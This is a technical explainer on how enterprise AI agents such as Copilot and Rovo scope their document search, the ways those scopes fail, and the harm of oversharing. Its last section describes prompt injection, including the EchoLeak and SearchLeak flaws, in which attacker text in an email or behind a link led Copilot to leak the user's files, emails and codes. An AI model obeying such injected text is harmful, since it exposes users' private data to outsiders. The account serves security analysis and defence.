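The table compares these defaults with Copilot's. They apply when the connection is on and, where a service requires it, the user has signed in.

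| Product | What it can search if nobody narrows it | Who can narrow it | How finely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot agent with the SharePoint and OneDrive capability | All SharePoint and OneDrive content the user may open | The agent's developer | Site, library, folder or file |
| Rovo agent | Everything the user can access | The agent's builder | Confluence space, or page with its child pages; Jira project |
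| Rovo's index | The whole Atlassian site, plus connected services, trimmed to the user's permissions | Administrator | Whole Atlassian applications; SharePoint sites and subsites; Google shared drives |
| ChatGPT's SharePoint app | Everything the connected account can open (OpenAI implies this but does not state it) | Administrator | Site collection; sensitivity label |
| Claude's Microsoft 365 connector | Everything the user can open in the approved services | Administrator; user, during a chat | Whole service; individual tool |
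| Microsoft's federated connectors | Whatever the user's account can read in the outside service | Administrator; user | Whole connector; administrators can also limit it to groups of users |
| Gemini in Google Workspace | The same Workspace data as the user | Administrator | Some or all Workspace data |

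## Can a scope be set and still fail to narrow the search?

Yes, a builder can fill in the field meant to narrow an agent's search and still leave it searching everything the user has permission to open. Microsoft documents one such case, in which its Retrieval API runs a search without the filter if the filter contains a syntax error. The evidence for other cases is weaker and comes from users' reports or from inference about what a configuration format allows.

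### A filter with a typing mistake

Developers can narrow a Retrieval API search with the optional `filterExpression` field. The field takes a condition written in Keyword Query Language (KQL), Microsoft's search syntax, and can refer to properties such as a file's path, author or title. According to Microsoft's *Retrieve grounding data*, the API applies no scoping by default.

This request, adapted from one of Microsoft's examples, limits the search to the HR site:

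```json
{
  "queryString": "How many weeks of parental leave can I take?",
  "dataSource": "sharePoint",
  "filterExpression": "path:\"https://contoso.sharepoint.com/sites/HR/\""
}
```

The employee in the running example can open 700 items on that site, so the API picks its passages from those 700. Now suppose the developer leaves out the quotation mark that closes the address:

```json
{
  "queryString": "How many weeks of parental leave can I take?",
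  "dataSource": "sharePoint",
  "filterExpression": "path:\"https://contoso.sharepoint.com/sites/HR/"
}
```

This is still valid JSON, because JSON treats the whole filter as text. The mistake is in the KQL inside it. Microsoft doesn't list which mistakes count as incorrect syntax, but an unclosed quotation mark is a likely one. Microsoft states that with incorrect syntax, the query "successfully executes with no scoping". The API then picks its passages from all 40,000 items the employee can open.

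The developer gets little warning, because the query succeeds and presumably returns the usual success code and a normal-looking set of results. A question about parental leave will probably bring up the leave policy whether or not the scope works, since that policy is the best match in both cases. The fault might show only when an HR manager asks about holiday pay and gets passages from the payroll files. Each result includes its web address, so a program could detect the problem if the developer had written a check for it.

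A filter can also break long after testing. If a program builds the filter from the title of a document that the user picks, `Title:"Parental leave"` works, but a title containing quotation marks could produce invalid KQL. The program would then search everything whenever a user picks that document.

A wrong address probably narrows the search too much rather than too little. Microsoft warns developers not to use a sharing link, or the URL in the browser's address bar, as a path. It doesn't say what happens if they do, but such a link can be valid KQL and still match no document's path. The search would then probably return nothing, which the developer would notice at once.

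How much a failed filter matters depends on why the developer used it. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Running Copilot Retrieval Searches with the Microsoft Graph PowerShell SDK* (2026) presents the filter as a way to make results more accurate. Its example limits results to Word documents last modified between November 2025 and January 2026. If that filter failed, an answer might draw on an old spreadsheet, which would be little more than a nuisance.

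Microsoft also recommends filters for stricter purposes, such as ensuring that responses in finance and legal applications include only approved sources. It also describes a consulting firm with two major clients who compete. Microsoft relies on permissions to keep the two clients' documents apart, and those permissions still apply when a filter fails. But if a partner is allowed to open both clients' files, only the filter would keep one client's material out of a briefing for the other.

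For content from outside systems, developers can name the connections to search in a separate list of IDs, which doesn't use KQL. Microsoft's rule mentions only the filter, so the list should still apply if the KQL contains a mistake. The search would then widen to everything in the named connections, but not to the organisation's other connections. This is an inference, since Microsoft doesn't describe what happens when the list is combined with a faulty filter.

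The manifest for declarative agents also accepts KQL, in the `additional_search_terms` field of a connector entry. Microsoft doesn't say what the agent does if that query is faulty, so the Retrieval API's rule might apply but can't be assumed to. The same is true of Work IQ Retrieve, a newer tool for grounding agents that Pialorsi (2026) presented in *Work IQ* on Microsoft's developer blog in October.

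### Lists with nothing in them

A manifest can include a scoping array with no entries. This could happen when someone deletes the last entry, or when a script builds the manifest from a spreadsheet with no rows. Microsoft's reference explains what happens when the array is missing, but not when it is empty.

The machine-readable schema that Microsoft publishes for version 1.7 rules out some of these values and permits others:

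| Scoping array | May the array be empty? | May an entry have no fields? |
|---|---|---|
| SharePoint `items_by_url` | No | Yes |
| SharePoint `items_by_sharepoint_ids` | No | Yes |
| Connectors `connections` | No | No |
| Web `sites` | No | No |
| Teams `urls` | Yes | No |
| Meetings `items_by_id` | Yes | No |
| Email `folders` | Yes | No |
| Dataverse `knowledge_sources` | Yes | Yes |

So the schema allows this SharePoint capability, whose only entry identifies nothing:

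```json
{
  "name": "OneDriveAndSharePoint",
  "items_by_sharepoint_ids": [ {} ]
}
```

Some of the stricter rows have gaps too. A Teams entry must have a `url`, but the schema allows that URL to be an empty string. A connector entry must name its connection, but the filters inside it, such as the list of container names, can be empty.

Microsoft doesn't document what any of these values do. Copilot might reject the manifest, search nothing, or ignore the empty value and search everything, as it does when the array is missing. Developers can't infer the answer from other products, since even OpenAI's empty lists don't all have the same effect. They can find out only by testing, and Microsoft could later change the behaviour.

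### Errors that a validator may miss

Developers often run a validator, a program that checks a manifest against the schema, before they publish. Some validators may catch less than the table suggests, because Microsoft's schema declares that it follows draft-04 of the JSON Schema standard but uses two keywords, `const` and `propertyNames`, that were not added until draft-06, according to the JSON Schema project's release notes.

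A validator that follows draft-04 may skip keywords it doesn't recognise. *Idea*, a GitHub feature request for a Python validator, describes a failed test that a developer traced to this cause. The test's schema used `const` under draft-04, and the developer asked for a warning in such cases.

The schema contains twelve sets of rules, one for each capability, and accepts a capability that satisfies any of them. `const` ties each set to one capability's name, and `propertyNames` lists the fields that the set permits. A validator that skipped both keywords would accept a SharePoint capability with an empty `items_by_url`. The capability would fail the SharePoint rules but pass the rules for the code interpreter, which would then require only a name.

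The same validator would also accept a misspelt field name such as `item_by_url`.

This is an inference from the schema, and not every validator would behave this way. Ajv's *Strict mode* explains that Ajv, a JavaScript validator, by default refuses to load schemas containing certain keywords it would otherwise ignore. Microsoft's reference states that an unrecognised property makes the entire manifest invalid, so Copilot itself should reject `item_by_url` even if the developer's validator missed it. The reference contains no such rule for empty arrays, so a developer whose validator misses an empty array can't count on Copilot to catch it.

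### Entries that cover too much

A scope can also be valid and complete but far too wide. Microsoft documents that an Agent Builder agent given a SharePoint address searches that address and everything beneath it. In Microsoft's example, an agent given `contoso.sharepoint.com/sites` also searches `contoso.sharepoint.com/sites/policies`. The same scope includes every other site whose address begins the same way.

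Suppose a builder shortens the HR site's address to `contoso.sharepoint.com/sites`, perhaps because the full address gave an error. If the employee's 40,000 items are all on sites under that address, the agent can retrieve all of them. A reviewer would still see one SharePoint source listed. The manifest reference doesn't repeat the rule about subpaths, but Agent Builder produces declarative agents too, so `items_by_url` probably works the same way.

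In its two-site example of a Retrieval API filter, Microsoft ends one address with a slash but not the other. Microsoft doesn't say whether a filter for `/sites/HR` would also match a neighbouring site called `/sites/HR-Investigations`. The filter would match both if the search compares only the characters in the filter.

The documented `search_associated_sites` setting can widen a scope by adding the sites linked to a hub site. The manifest shows only the hub's ID, so a reader can't tell from it how many sites the agent covers. Microsoft doesn't specify whether Copilot looks up the linked sites at each search. If it does, the scope would also grow whenever somebody linked another site to the hub.

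Sometimes the tool has no setting as narrow as the builder needs. Agent Builder lets a builder choose up to five Teams chats, including meeting chats, but not individual meetings. To give an agent the transcript of one weekly HR meeting, the builder has to select "My Teams chats and meetings", and the agent then searches all of the user's meeting transcripts and their whole calendar.

### Why an instruction isn't a scope

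Builders can also write the limit into the agent's instructions, for example "Use only the published HR policies." These instructions go to the model, while the search service takes its limits from the manifest or the request. The instruction may influence what the model searches for and which passages it uses, but the service can still return passages from other documents. Once those passages are in the prompt, the model may use them in its answer despite the instruction.

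That judgement can fail even when the model tries to comply. Suppose the search returns a document called "Parental leave policy 2027" from a project site where a working group is drafting changes. The model may reasonably take it for a published HR policy and tell the employee about leave that doesn't exist yet. A scope limited to the library of published policies would have kept the draft from reaching the model.

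Some settings look like scopes but work more like instructions. According to Microsoft, Agent Builder's "Only use specified sources" switch makes the agent prefer its knowledge sources to the model's general knowledge when a question calls for a search. If the agent finds nothing relevant, it tells the user. Microsoft describes no effect on which files the search can return, and says Agent Builder can't fully block general knowledge. The manifest's `discourage_model_knowledge` setting has a similar purpose and works by adding instructions to the prompt.

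Atlassian's Rovo uses a similar label, "Only reference these sources", for an actual limit on sources, so a builder who knows Rovo could easily expect Microsoft's switch to do the same.

Companies can use a Rovo connector to index websites of their choice, but Atlassian's *Allow granular control over custom website ingested data as knowledge sources*, an entry on its public tracker, reports that builders couldn't select one of those sites as a source for an agent. Rovo grouped all web pages under a single option, "Atlassian Public Documentation", so choosing the company's own site also included Atlassian's help pages. Builders couldn't select one section of a site either. The entry gives no official workaround and suggests only writing instructions that filter responses by URL. Atlassian lists the request as unresolved.

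### Rovo agents that answered from other sources

Some Rovo users have reported that agents used sources outside those selected for them. In *Rovo agents*, Oliveira (2025) reports selecting one space as an agent's knowledge base and telling the agent never to give information from anywhere else. The agent still used other spaces and Jira projects, and its sources varied with the person asking.

In the accepted reply, another forum member said that an agent always keeps its default knowledge (everything the user can access), even after a builder limits its sources. This contradicts Atlassian's documentation. A simpler explanation is that Oliveira selected the space without turning on "Only reference these sources", a setting the post doesn't mention. Default knowledge would then still apply, and the results would vary with each user's permissions, as Oliveira saw.

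In *Rovo agent not respecting selected knowledge sources?*, Slosburg (2025) reports selecting a few Confluence pages and Slack but still getting answers drawn partly or entirely from Google Drive. Adding an instruction to use only the selected sources made no apparent difference. A forum member suggested that Rovo might fall back on other connected sources when it finds no good answer in the selected ones, or that the behaviour might be a bug. Slosburg replied that the settings were correct and the selected sources did contain the answers, and the thread ends without a diagnosis.

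A Rovo agent can also get content through plugins, without going through its list of sources. Atlassian lists some plugins as relevant to all sources. One of these reads the contents of certain web addresses, including the page open in the user's browser, and another fetches the user's recent activity in Jira and Confluence. Atlassian says it adapts an agent's plugins to the agent's chosen knowledge, but doesn't say whether these two are limited to the listed sources.

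An agent can also get information through actions, the tasks it can carry out. In *Can a Rovo Agent be scoped to Teamwork Graph connector objects only?*, a thread on Atlassian's developer forum, one reply describes custom actions whose only job is to fetch information from Jira, and adds that users can paste in their own material.

Reports from June 2026 suggest that Rovo may since have become stricter. Singh (2026), in *Custom Rovo Agent No Longer Respects Dynamic Context Selection in Chat Interface*, complains that agents now use only their configured sources, whereas users could previously add a Confluence space or Jira board in the chat.

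The same month, Prashanth (2026), in *How are we validating Rovo Agent data boundaries before production rollout?*, reported asking a scoped agent which projects it could access and getting back only the chosen ones. This is weak evidence, because an agent could list its configured sources correctly while its searches went beyond them. Another user in the thread recommended a better test, which is to ask about a specific ticket outside the scope. Prashanth found logs of administrative actions in Rovo but no record of which sources an agent had searched for a particular question. Without that record, a builder who gets a stray answer can't easily tell whether it came from the search, a plugin or something the user had added to the chat.

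## Why do products treat a missing scope as everything?

The most likely reason is that these products treat the list of sources as a search filter. When someone searches a shoe shop's website without choosing a brand, the site shows every brand. Access control works the other way round, so an employee who hasn't been given a key to the server room can't go in. A missing list of sources could follow either rule. The search rule is more convenient, but an agent's list of sources also serves largely as access control, because it limits what the agent can reach.

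### A filter that works like a grant

Microsoft gives advice on writing both "filtered" and "unfiltered" queries for its Retrieval API, so it treats a request without a filter as normal. That makes sense for a single search, because a filter is a set of conditions that each result must meet, and if there are no conditions, every result qualifies. Adding a condition, such as a date range or a file type, can only shrink the results.

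*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 survey by Saltzer and Schroeder that is still a standard reference in computer security, defines granting as authorising a "principal", such as a user, to access certain information. A principal with no grants has no access, and each new grant can only add access.

The scoping array in a Copilot agent's manifest behaves like a list of grants as soon as it has one entry, because each further entry adds content. Suppose the developer of the HR policy agent lists the HR site and then a benefits site, where the employee can open another 900 items:

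| Sources in the manifest | Items the agent can retrieve under Microsoft's rule | Items under a consistent grant rule |
|---|---|---|
| No list | 40,000 | 0 |
| HR site | 700 | 700 |
| HR site and benefits site | 1,600 | 1,600 |

If L₁ to Lₙ are the contents of the listed sources, the agent scope is their union:

S(a) = L₁ ∪ L₂ ∪ … ∪ Lₙ

The union of no sets is the empty set, so under this formula, an agent with no list would have nothing to search. Microsoft makes an exception and lets it search everything the capability covers.

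Online shops make the same exception with their brand checkboxes. Ticking no brands shows every shoe, ticking one narrows the results, and ticking another widens them again. This causes little trouble because shoppers see the results and can change the boxes. But an agent's developer sets the list once for everyone who will use the agent. The list then works as a grant of access, since it determines what a program may read on other people's behalf.

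The manifest also mixes the two rules, because a missing capability gives the agent no access. Saltzer and Schroeder argue that people make fewer mistakes when a protection mechanism matches their mental image of what they want to protect. A developer who has learned the rule for capabilities could easily expect a missing list to give no access either.

### What access-control theory recommends

Saltzer and Schroeder call their rule for this situation *fail-safe defaults*: "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." Under this rule, nobody has access until the system identifies a reason to allow it. They credit E. Glaser with suggesting the idea in 1965.

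Part of their argument is that nobody will think carefully about every object in a large system, so it is safer if an overlooked object stays closed. The sales team's customer database in the earlier example is such an object, because nobody had connected it when the developer published the HR agent.

They also argue that a mistake in a mechanism that grants access tends to shut somebody out, which that person will soon notice, while a mistake in one that excludes people tends to let them in, which may go unnoticed in normal use. The Retrieval API's faulty filters fail in the second way.

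*OAuth 2.0* (Hardt, 2012) is a standard that lets one program use another service on a person's behalf. The program can list the access it wants in an optional field called `scope`. If it omits the field, section 3.3 requires the server to either use a predefined default or refuse the request. The server should document its default, and it must report the granted scope to the program if that differs from the scope requested.

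The standard doesn't require the default to be narrow. In February 2012 a developer asked on the OAuth working group's mailing list whether the default could be the maximum scope the person's authorisation allowed. Justin (2012), in *Clarification on section 3.3*, replied that scope is up to the server. A manifest isn't an OAuth request, but Microsoft's rule for SharePoint would meet the standard because it is fixed in advance and documented. Microsoft's default for email is undocumented, so it wouldn't follow the standard's advice on documentation.

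In an earlier exchange on the same list, a developer complained that a program written to the draft standard didn't work with a major vendor's server, because the vendor required the `scope` field. The reply, EHL (2012), *Seeking Clarification*, is signed with the initials of Eran Hammer-Lahav, an editor of the standard. It said that vendors may reject a missing scope, but that Hammer-Lahav would rather define a default "sufficient in most cases". The vendor's refusal broke the developer's program, but it also revealed the omission straight away, as Saltzer and Schroeder would have predicted.

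Saltzer and Schroeder apply least privilege to "every program and every user", and an agent is a program with a much narrower job than its user. Under that principle, the agent should have narrower access than its user, even though a defender of wide defaults could argue that permission trimming is already a fail-safe default because a file stays closed until somebody grants access to it.

They treat a violation of their principles as a sign of possible trouble, though, rather than as the breach of an absolute rule. They advise designers to check that they have dealt with the trouble or that it doesn't matter. Whether trimming deals with it depends on what can go wrong when an assistant reads files that its user is allowed to open.

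### The case for a wide default

One of the main arguments for this default is that users' permissions still limit what an unscoped search can return. Microsoft makes this point in its guide to the Retrieval API, but as a reassurance about security, not as its reason for making the filter optional.

Agent Builder turns on data about colleagues by default. Microsoft says it does this to give users more personalised and context-aware answers.

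The other arguments are inferences from how the products work. One is that somebody building their first agent can write a few instructions, ask a question and get an answer without setting a scope. If an unscoped agent could search nothing, that first test would fail, and the builder might not know why. Hammer-Lahav reasoned similarly about OAuth, preferring a default that suits most cases.

Another reason is that people's questions don't follow departmental boundaries. *Benchmarking Deep Search over Heterogeneous Enterprise Data* (Choubey, Peng and colleagues, 2025) includes a workplace question about which features a team discussed but never built. To answer it, an assistant has to find proposals in chats and meeting transcripts, then check them against records of changes to the code. If a developer lists only the meeting transcripts, the assistant can't answer the question. In the HR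 example, the form for claiming parental pay might be on the payroll team's site, and the developer might not know that.

Sources can also move. If the HR team moves its policies to a new site, an agent scoped to the old address will lose them, while an unscoped agent can still find them. Not every change breaks a list, however. According to Microsoft, an Agent Builder agent picks up the change when somebody renames or deletes a file it uses.

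Compatibility explains why Microsoft might keep treating a missing list as everything for existing agents, since many of them would stop finding anything if it suddenly meant no access. It doesn't explain why Microsoft chose that rule, which has been there since version 1.0 of the manifest, when there were no older manifests to protect. Nor does it explain why Microsoft has kept the rule in each new version. Each manifest declares its version, so Microsoft could require a list in a new version without affecting agents that use an old one.

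### Does a wider search give better answers?

Microsoft advises builders to narrow their agents to improve answer quality, which weakens the case for broad scope. It says that limiting an agent to particular Teams chats makes its answers more accurate and relevant. It also warns that an agent given all of a user's meetings might not have access to every transcript, depending on how large they are, so a broad setting can cover less than its name suggests.

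For SharePoint, Microsoft recommends naming individual files. Copilot searches the full contents of up to 20 named files, but if a developer names more, it returns content only from the 20 most relevant. The limit is five for files identified by ID. If a task needs only five of the eight files in a folder, for example, Microsoft advises listing those five instead of the folder. It also suggests keeping the named files to 300 pages in total.

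The HR policy agent needs 120 documents, so naming them all would exceed the limit. Its developer could name the few policies people ask about most, but the agent would miss the rest.

In *BM25 Wins at Scale*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how answers change as a company's document collection grows. They asked the same 500 questions about a fictional company at each collection size. The smallest collection had 1,144 documents, including every document needed to answer the questions and several hundred similar ones that were misleading or unhelpful. They then added the company's other documents in stages, up to 511,959.

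They tried several kinds of search. BM25 ranks passages by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. Dense retrieval compares vectors. A third system used a model that browsed folders, searched for keywords and opened files. The scores below, out of 100, combine correctness and completeness:

| Search method | 1,144 documents | 42,587 documents | 511,959 documents |
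|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 74.7 | 61.2 | 50.5 |
| Dense retrieval | 58.1 | 40.7 | 29.9 |
| Model browsing files | 77.4 | 58.9 | 30.7 |

All three got worse, although the collection always contained the answers. The first two columns roughly match the sizes of the HR site and of everything the employee can open in the running example. The scores don't predict how Copilot would do, because its search matches on both words and meaning, and the BM25 and dense systems used only five passages per question.

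A better search tool recovered some of the loss. When Wang and colleagues had the file-browsing model search with BM25 instead on 150 of the questions, its score on the full collection rose from 36.9 to 69.4. With BM25 it scored 90.1 on the smallest collection, so the extra documents still lowered its score by about 21 points.

Extra documents don't harm every part of every system. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) expanded a collection of about 100,000 documents to almost 9.8 million. The accuracy of one model using dense retrieval fell from 10.36% to 7.11%. But BM25 became better at finding relevant documents, probably because a larger collection gives a better estimate of which words are rare.

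The best way to search also changes with the size of the collection. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (Levy, Shlomov and Choshen, 2026) compared search designs on collections of 5,000 to 200,000 documents. The design that led on small collections trailed by 13.7% at 200,000 documents on a standard measure of ranking quality. A vendor that tunes its search for a whole tenant may therefore not have the best search for a single site.

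Choubey and colleagues tested the effect of narrowing an agent's search. They generated 39,190 messages, documents and other records for an imaginary software company with 30 products. The agent first searched all of them, then only the records for the product in the question, which made up about 3% of the text. Its average score rose from 32.96 to 43.41 out of 100 with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and from 25.41 to 41.86 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both models are old, and newer ones might score better in both conditions.

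The narrower search didn't reliably help the agent recognise questions that the records couldn't answer. The share that GPT-4o identified rose from 23.03% to 29.33%, but Gemini's fell from 63.66% to 57.22%.

A small scope can also let a model read everything in it without searching. When Choubey and colleagues gave Gemini all of a product's records at once, it scored 76.55, compared with 41.86 when it used search. GPT-4o did slightly worse with all the records, at 38.84, so the benefit depends on how well a model handles long texts.

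Good ranking can do much of what a scope does. *Decomposing Retrieval Failures in RAG for Long-Document Financial Question Answering* (Kobeissi and Langlais, 2026) tested search on 150 questions about companies' financial filings. A search across all the filings found on average 34% of the pages needed for an answer. Limiting the same search to the correct filing raised this to 60%. Kobeissi and Langlais then trained a model to rank pages from such filings, and it found 55% without being limited to the correct filing. But it found only 10% of the pages needed from transcripts of earnings calls, perhaps because the transcripts differed from most of its training material.

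### When the scope is too narrow

These experiments are biased towards narrow searches, because the researchers made sure the smaller collection contained the right documents. A builder's own list may leave some out.

*When More Documents Hurt RAG* (2026) shows how much searching the wrong source can reduce correctness. In one test, the questions never named the source that held the answer, and a small model's first choice of source was right only 33% of the time. Restricting the search strictly to the chosen source gave a correctness score of 56.4, about 22 points worse than searching everything. A softer form of scoping scored 82.7, which was 4.5 points better than searching everything. A developer who lists sources for an agent doesn't have to guess for each question, but the agent fails in the same way if the list lacks the right source.

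Searching a single source is often not enough to answer a question. Dhasade, Guerraoui and colleagues (2025) found in *Efficient Federated Search for Retrieval-Augmented Generation using Lightweight Routing* that the usefulness of four medical collections varied widely between sets of questions. They trained a small model to choose which collections to search for each question. This gave the same accuracy as searching everything and reduced the amount of data transferred by up to 80.65%.

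Narrowing the search works particularly well when the question indicates where to look. In *AMAQA* (2025), a model turned details in each question, such as dates, cities or chat names, into a filter. This raised the retrieval score from about 0.12 to 0.68, on a measure that equals 1 if the first relevant result is always at the top and 0.5 if it is always second. A fixed list can't adapt to each question like this, though a product could apply such a filter within the list.

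The figures from Wang and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how complete a list needs to be. Suppose an agent scores zero on any question whose answer lies outside its scope, and that r is the share of questions whose answers lie inside it. With BM25, a narrow scope of about 1,000 documents would score 74.7 × r, while a search of about 43,000 would score 61.2. The narrow scope does better if:

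r > 61.2 / 74.7 ≈ 0.82

With dense retrieval, the threshold is 40.7 / 58.1, or about 0.70. A leave-policy agent could meet either threshold with one well-kept library, since nearly all its questions concern the same few policies. A general assistant for the whole company couldn't meet either threshold with any single site. On these figures, a wide default is reasonable for the general assistant but a poor choice for a single-purpose agent.

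### Do builders ask for more than they need?

Wide defaults would matter less if builders usually narrowed them. Research on older software suggests that many developers end up with too much access even when they have to ask for it. Android developers list the permissions they want in a manifest, and an app doesn't get any permission its developer leaves out. *Android Permissions Demystified* (Felt et al., 2011) analysed 940 apps and found that about a third requested permissions they didn't use. The researchers found signs that developers were trying to request only what they needed, but sometimes made mistakes because of poor documentation.

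*Lost in Permissions*, a recent study of Microsoft 365 applications, found similarly excessive access, which developers also had to request. Someone who leaves a scoping array out of an agent's manifest gets broad access without requesting it, so excessive access could well be more common among agents. However, neither study counted agents with missing arrays, so neither shows how often builders keep the default.

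The Android result also suggests that changing the default wouldn't be enough. If Microsoft required a list, some developers would probably name all of SharePoint to make an error go away. Clearer documentation, starting with the undocumented defaults for email and Dataverse, would help developers who are trying to request less access.

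## What is the harm if the assistant shows only what its user may open?

An agent that respects permissions never shows people a file they couldn't already open. One could argue, then, that a missing list of sources does no harm and that any fault lies in the permissions. Petri's *Copilot Didn’t Overshare Your Data. Your Permissions Did*, an article from an IT publication, gives the example of a finance analyst who asks Copilot to summarise compensation trends. The answer draws on a spreadsheet of payroll bonuses, which she could always open but had never looked for. Petri argues that Copilot did its job and that the company's mistake was leaving the spreadsheet open to her. Microsoft's *Assess and Remediate Data Oversharing for Copilot Readiness* likewise states that Copilot "does not elevate access".

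The objection is stronger in a company that has already bought Copilot for its staff. According to Microsoft, Copilot's general chat draws on a user's documents, emails, calendar, chats, meetings and contacts. If the employee in the running example has a licence, the general chat can already search the same 40,000 items as an unscoped HR policy agent, so the agent gives the employee no new access. The range of content the general chat can use is also growing. Microsoft has told customers that Copilot may use content from private communities and private events, within each user's permissions, and that administrators can't turn this off.

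The objection is right that narrowing the HR agent doesn't reduce what a licensed employee can find with Copilot as a whole. It is weaker for employees without a licence, who can still use agents if their organisation pays for metered usage. An unscoped HR agent might be the only AI search they have, and it would cover everything they may read. The objection also depends on results being trimmed to the user's own permissions, so it doesn't apply to agents that run on their builder's credentials.

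Even where trimming works, a permission records only that somebody may open a file, not how likely they are to come across it or whether the assistant is following their instructions or someone else's.

### Files that were safe because nobody looked

Companies overshare files in several ways that are hard to notice. One is the organisation-wide link, which saves the sender from choosing names but lets any employee who has it open the file. Microsoft doesn't add a file to the tenant's index just because someone has created such a link, which limits the harm in Copilot.

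The group called "Everyone except external users" is more dangerous. This built-in SharePoint group contains every account in the organisation except guests. If someone adds it to an HR site, every employee becomes an authorised reader, so permission trimming does not hide the site's content from them. In Microsoft's example of this case, sensitive HR documents could go unnoticed as long as people had to navigate to them, but with Copilot they appear as soon as someone asks a matching question.

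Broken inheritance is harder to spot. A folder in SharePoint normally takes its permissions from the library that contains it, but someone can give the folder its own permissions. Petri describes folders that end up with a wider audience than the restricted libraries containing them. An owner who checks only the library's permissions will see nothing wrong. Petri also mentions employees who change jobs and keep their old access "for a while", and then everyone forgets about it.

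The harm from an overshared file depends on whether the wrong person may open it and how likely they are to find it. An assistant changes only how likely they are to find it. As an invented example, suppose careless sharing lets an employee open 5,000 files, and ordinary browsing gives each file a 1 in 10,000 chance of being seen in a year. The employee will then see one of them every two years on average. If an assistant raises the chance to 1 in 100, the average rises to 50 a year, although nobody has changed a permission. An assistant can therefore increase the harm even when the employee already had access to every file it shows.

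Employees could already type "bonus" into SharePoint's search box and find any matching file they were allowed to open, but they had to think of looking. Copilot also matches by meaning, and it can return such files to people who were looking for something else, like the analyst who asked about compensation trends.

A narrower agent helps prevent this kind of accident. If the HR policy agent can search only the library of published policies, a question about parental leave can't bring up a stray salary file from another site. The agent's scope won't stop an employee deliberately looking for salaries, since they can use the general chat or the search box.

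Accidents can also happen when every permission is correct. Suppose the HR manager asks an unscoped agent to draft a message to all staff about holiday pay. The agent retrieves a payroll file she is allowed to read and includes one employee's pay as an example. If she sends the draft without noticing, the whole company sees it. Trimming checked her access to the file but not the access of the staff who would receive the message, so only a narrower scope would have kept the file out of the draft.

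### How often does it happen?

The available figures come mostly from companies that sell remedies. ShareGate, which sells software for managing Microsoft 365, reports a survey of 851 IT leaders in *The State of Microsoft 365 2026* (2026). Of these, 29% said AI had surfaced data it shouldn't have had access to, 63% reported no such incident and 8% weren't sure. Yet 93% were confident that their governance framework was ready for AI. Since only 7% were not confident, at least 22% of the sample reported an incident and were confident anyway.

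Salivio (2026) adds in *UK firms face AI data exposure despite Copilot confidence* that Centiment conducted the survey for ShareGate in the United States, Canada and five European countries. Only 51% of respondents had completed an organisation-wide governance review after turning on AI tools. According to HRD's *AI governance gap exposes sensitive Microsoft 365 data*, the exposed material included customer records (36%), HR records (30%) and financial data (25%).

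The 29% measures what IT leaders believe or remember, not incidents counted in logs. The question is also ambiguous, because "data it shouldn't have had access to" could describe a software fault or a file that a careless colleague had shared with everyone. ShareGate thinks the second is more common. HRD quotes the company as saying of most cases, "The permissions were already there. Copilot just followed them."

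ShareGate also found that the most confident teams reported more incidents than average, and takes this as a sign that their confidence is misplaced. That may be true, but teams that check more carefully would also find more incidents, and they might have good reason to feel confident.

Concentric AI, a data security company, used its own software to count records at its customers. The company's *Data Risk Report 2H 2025* (2025) states that Copilot accessed an average of almost three million sensitive records per organisation between January and June 2025. The sample covers customers in six industries, but the company doesn't say how many customers it includes.

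The figure is hard to interpret because Concentric AI doesn't define "accessed". Concentric AI also reports an average of just over 3,000 interactions between users and Copilot per organisation, or nearly 1,000 sensitive records per interaction. Microsoft's Retrieval API returns at most 25 results per request, so Copilot is unlikely to have given the model close to that many documents each time. "Accessed" may instead include files that Copilot could have searched, or that its software scanned in some other way.

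The method also raises the averages. Concentric AI removed outliers and then left out values below 1,000, assuming that those customers had already dealt with the problem. An organisation where Copilot accessed 500 sensitive records would have been left out of the average instead of lowering it.

Its figures on sharing are closer to a measure of oversharing. On average, 57% of the records that organisations shared with all their staff contained sensitive information, rising to 71% in financial services and 70% in healthcare. More than a third of records with "Anyone" links, which people can open without signing in, were sensitive. But these are percentages of shared records, so they don't show what proportion of all sensitive records was overshared. Some of the sharing may also have been intentional.

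Neither company separates general chat from agents, or agents with a list of sources from agents without one, so none of these figures can show how much harm an unscoped agent causes. Researchers could measure this by putting the same employees' questions to a scoped and an unscoped version of an agent, then counting the sensitive passages each retrieved that weren't needed for the answer. No independent study seems to have done this, or to have counted oversharing through Copilot across many organisations.

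### When the instructions come from an outsider

So far, the person asking the question has also controlled the assistant. With *prompt injection*, an attacker can make the model follow their instructions by putting them in something it will read, such as an email or a shared document. The model receives the user's question and the retrieved passages together, and can't reliably distinguish the instructions it should follow from those it shouldn't.

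Trimming doesn't protect against this, because the assistant searches on behalf of the legitimate user and retrieves only documents that user may open. An attacker with no permissions of their own can therefore benefit from the user's.

Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, calls the three conditions for this kind of theft the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious text, and a way to send data out. Agent scope affects the first two because it determines which private documents the agent can retrieve and which documents could carry an attacker's text into the prompt.

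EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, met all three conditions. Aim Labs, which later became Cato AI Labs, found the flaw and described it in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025). The attacker only had to email someone in the organisation. The attack was "zero-click" because the victim didn't have to click on anything, though they did have to use Copilot as usual afterwards.

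The attack could expose anything in the text that Copilot gave the model, including the chat history, whatever Copilot had retrieved from the victim's mail, files and Teams chats, and details such as the names of the user and the organisation. *EchoLeak* (2025), an academic case study, notes that Copilot could read the victim's emails and any files the victim could access. It also lists several defences Microsoft already had in place, including a classifier meant to detect injected instructions.

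Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025 and Microsoft finished fixing it in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. He adds that, as far as Aim Labs knows, no setting available to administrators would have prevented the attack.

Ravia calls the underlying fault an "LLM scope violation", in which text from an untrusted source makes the model use trusted data without the user's consent. This differs from agent scope. A violation could still occur in an agent with a carefully chosen list of sources if one of them contained an attacker's text.

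*SearchLeak* (2026), published in June by the data security company Varonis, describes a second case, a flaw in Copilot's enterprise search that let an attacker steal data after the victim clicked one link to a genuine Microsoft address. The attacker could obtain meeting details, files from SharePoint and OneDrive, and emails, including security codes and password-reset links. Varonis says the files might contain, for example, salary information, earnings reports or acquisition plans. Microsoft rated the flaw (CVE-2026-42824) critical and fixed it.

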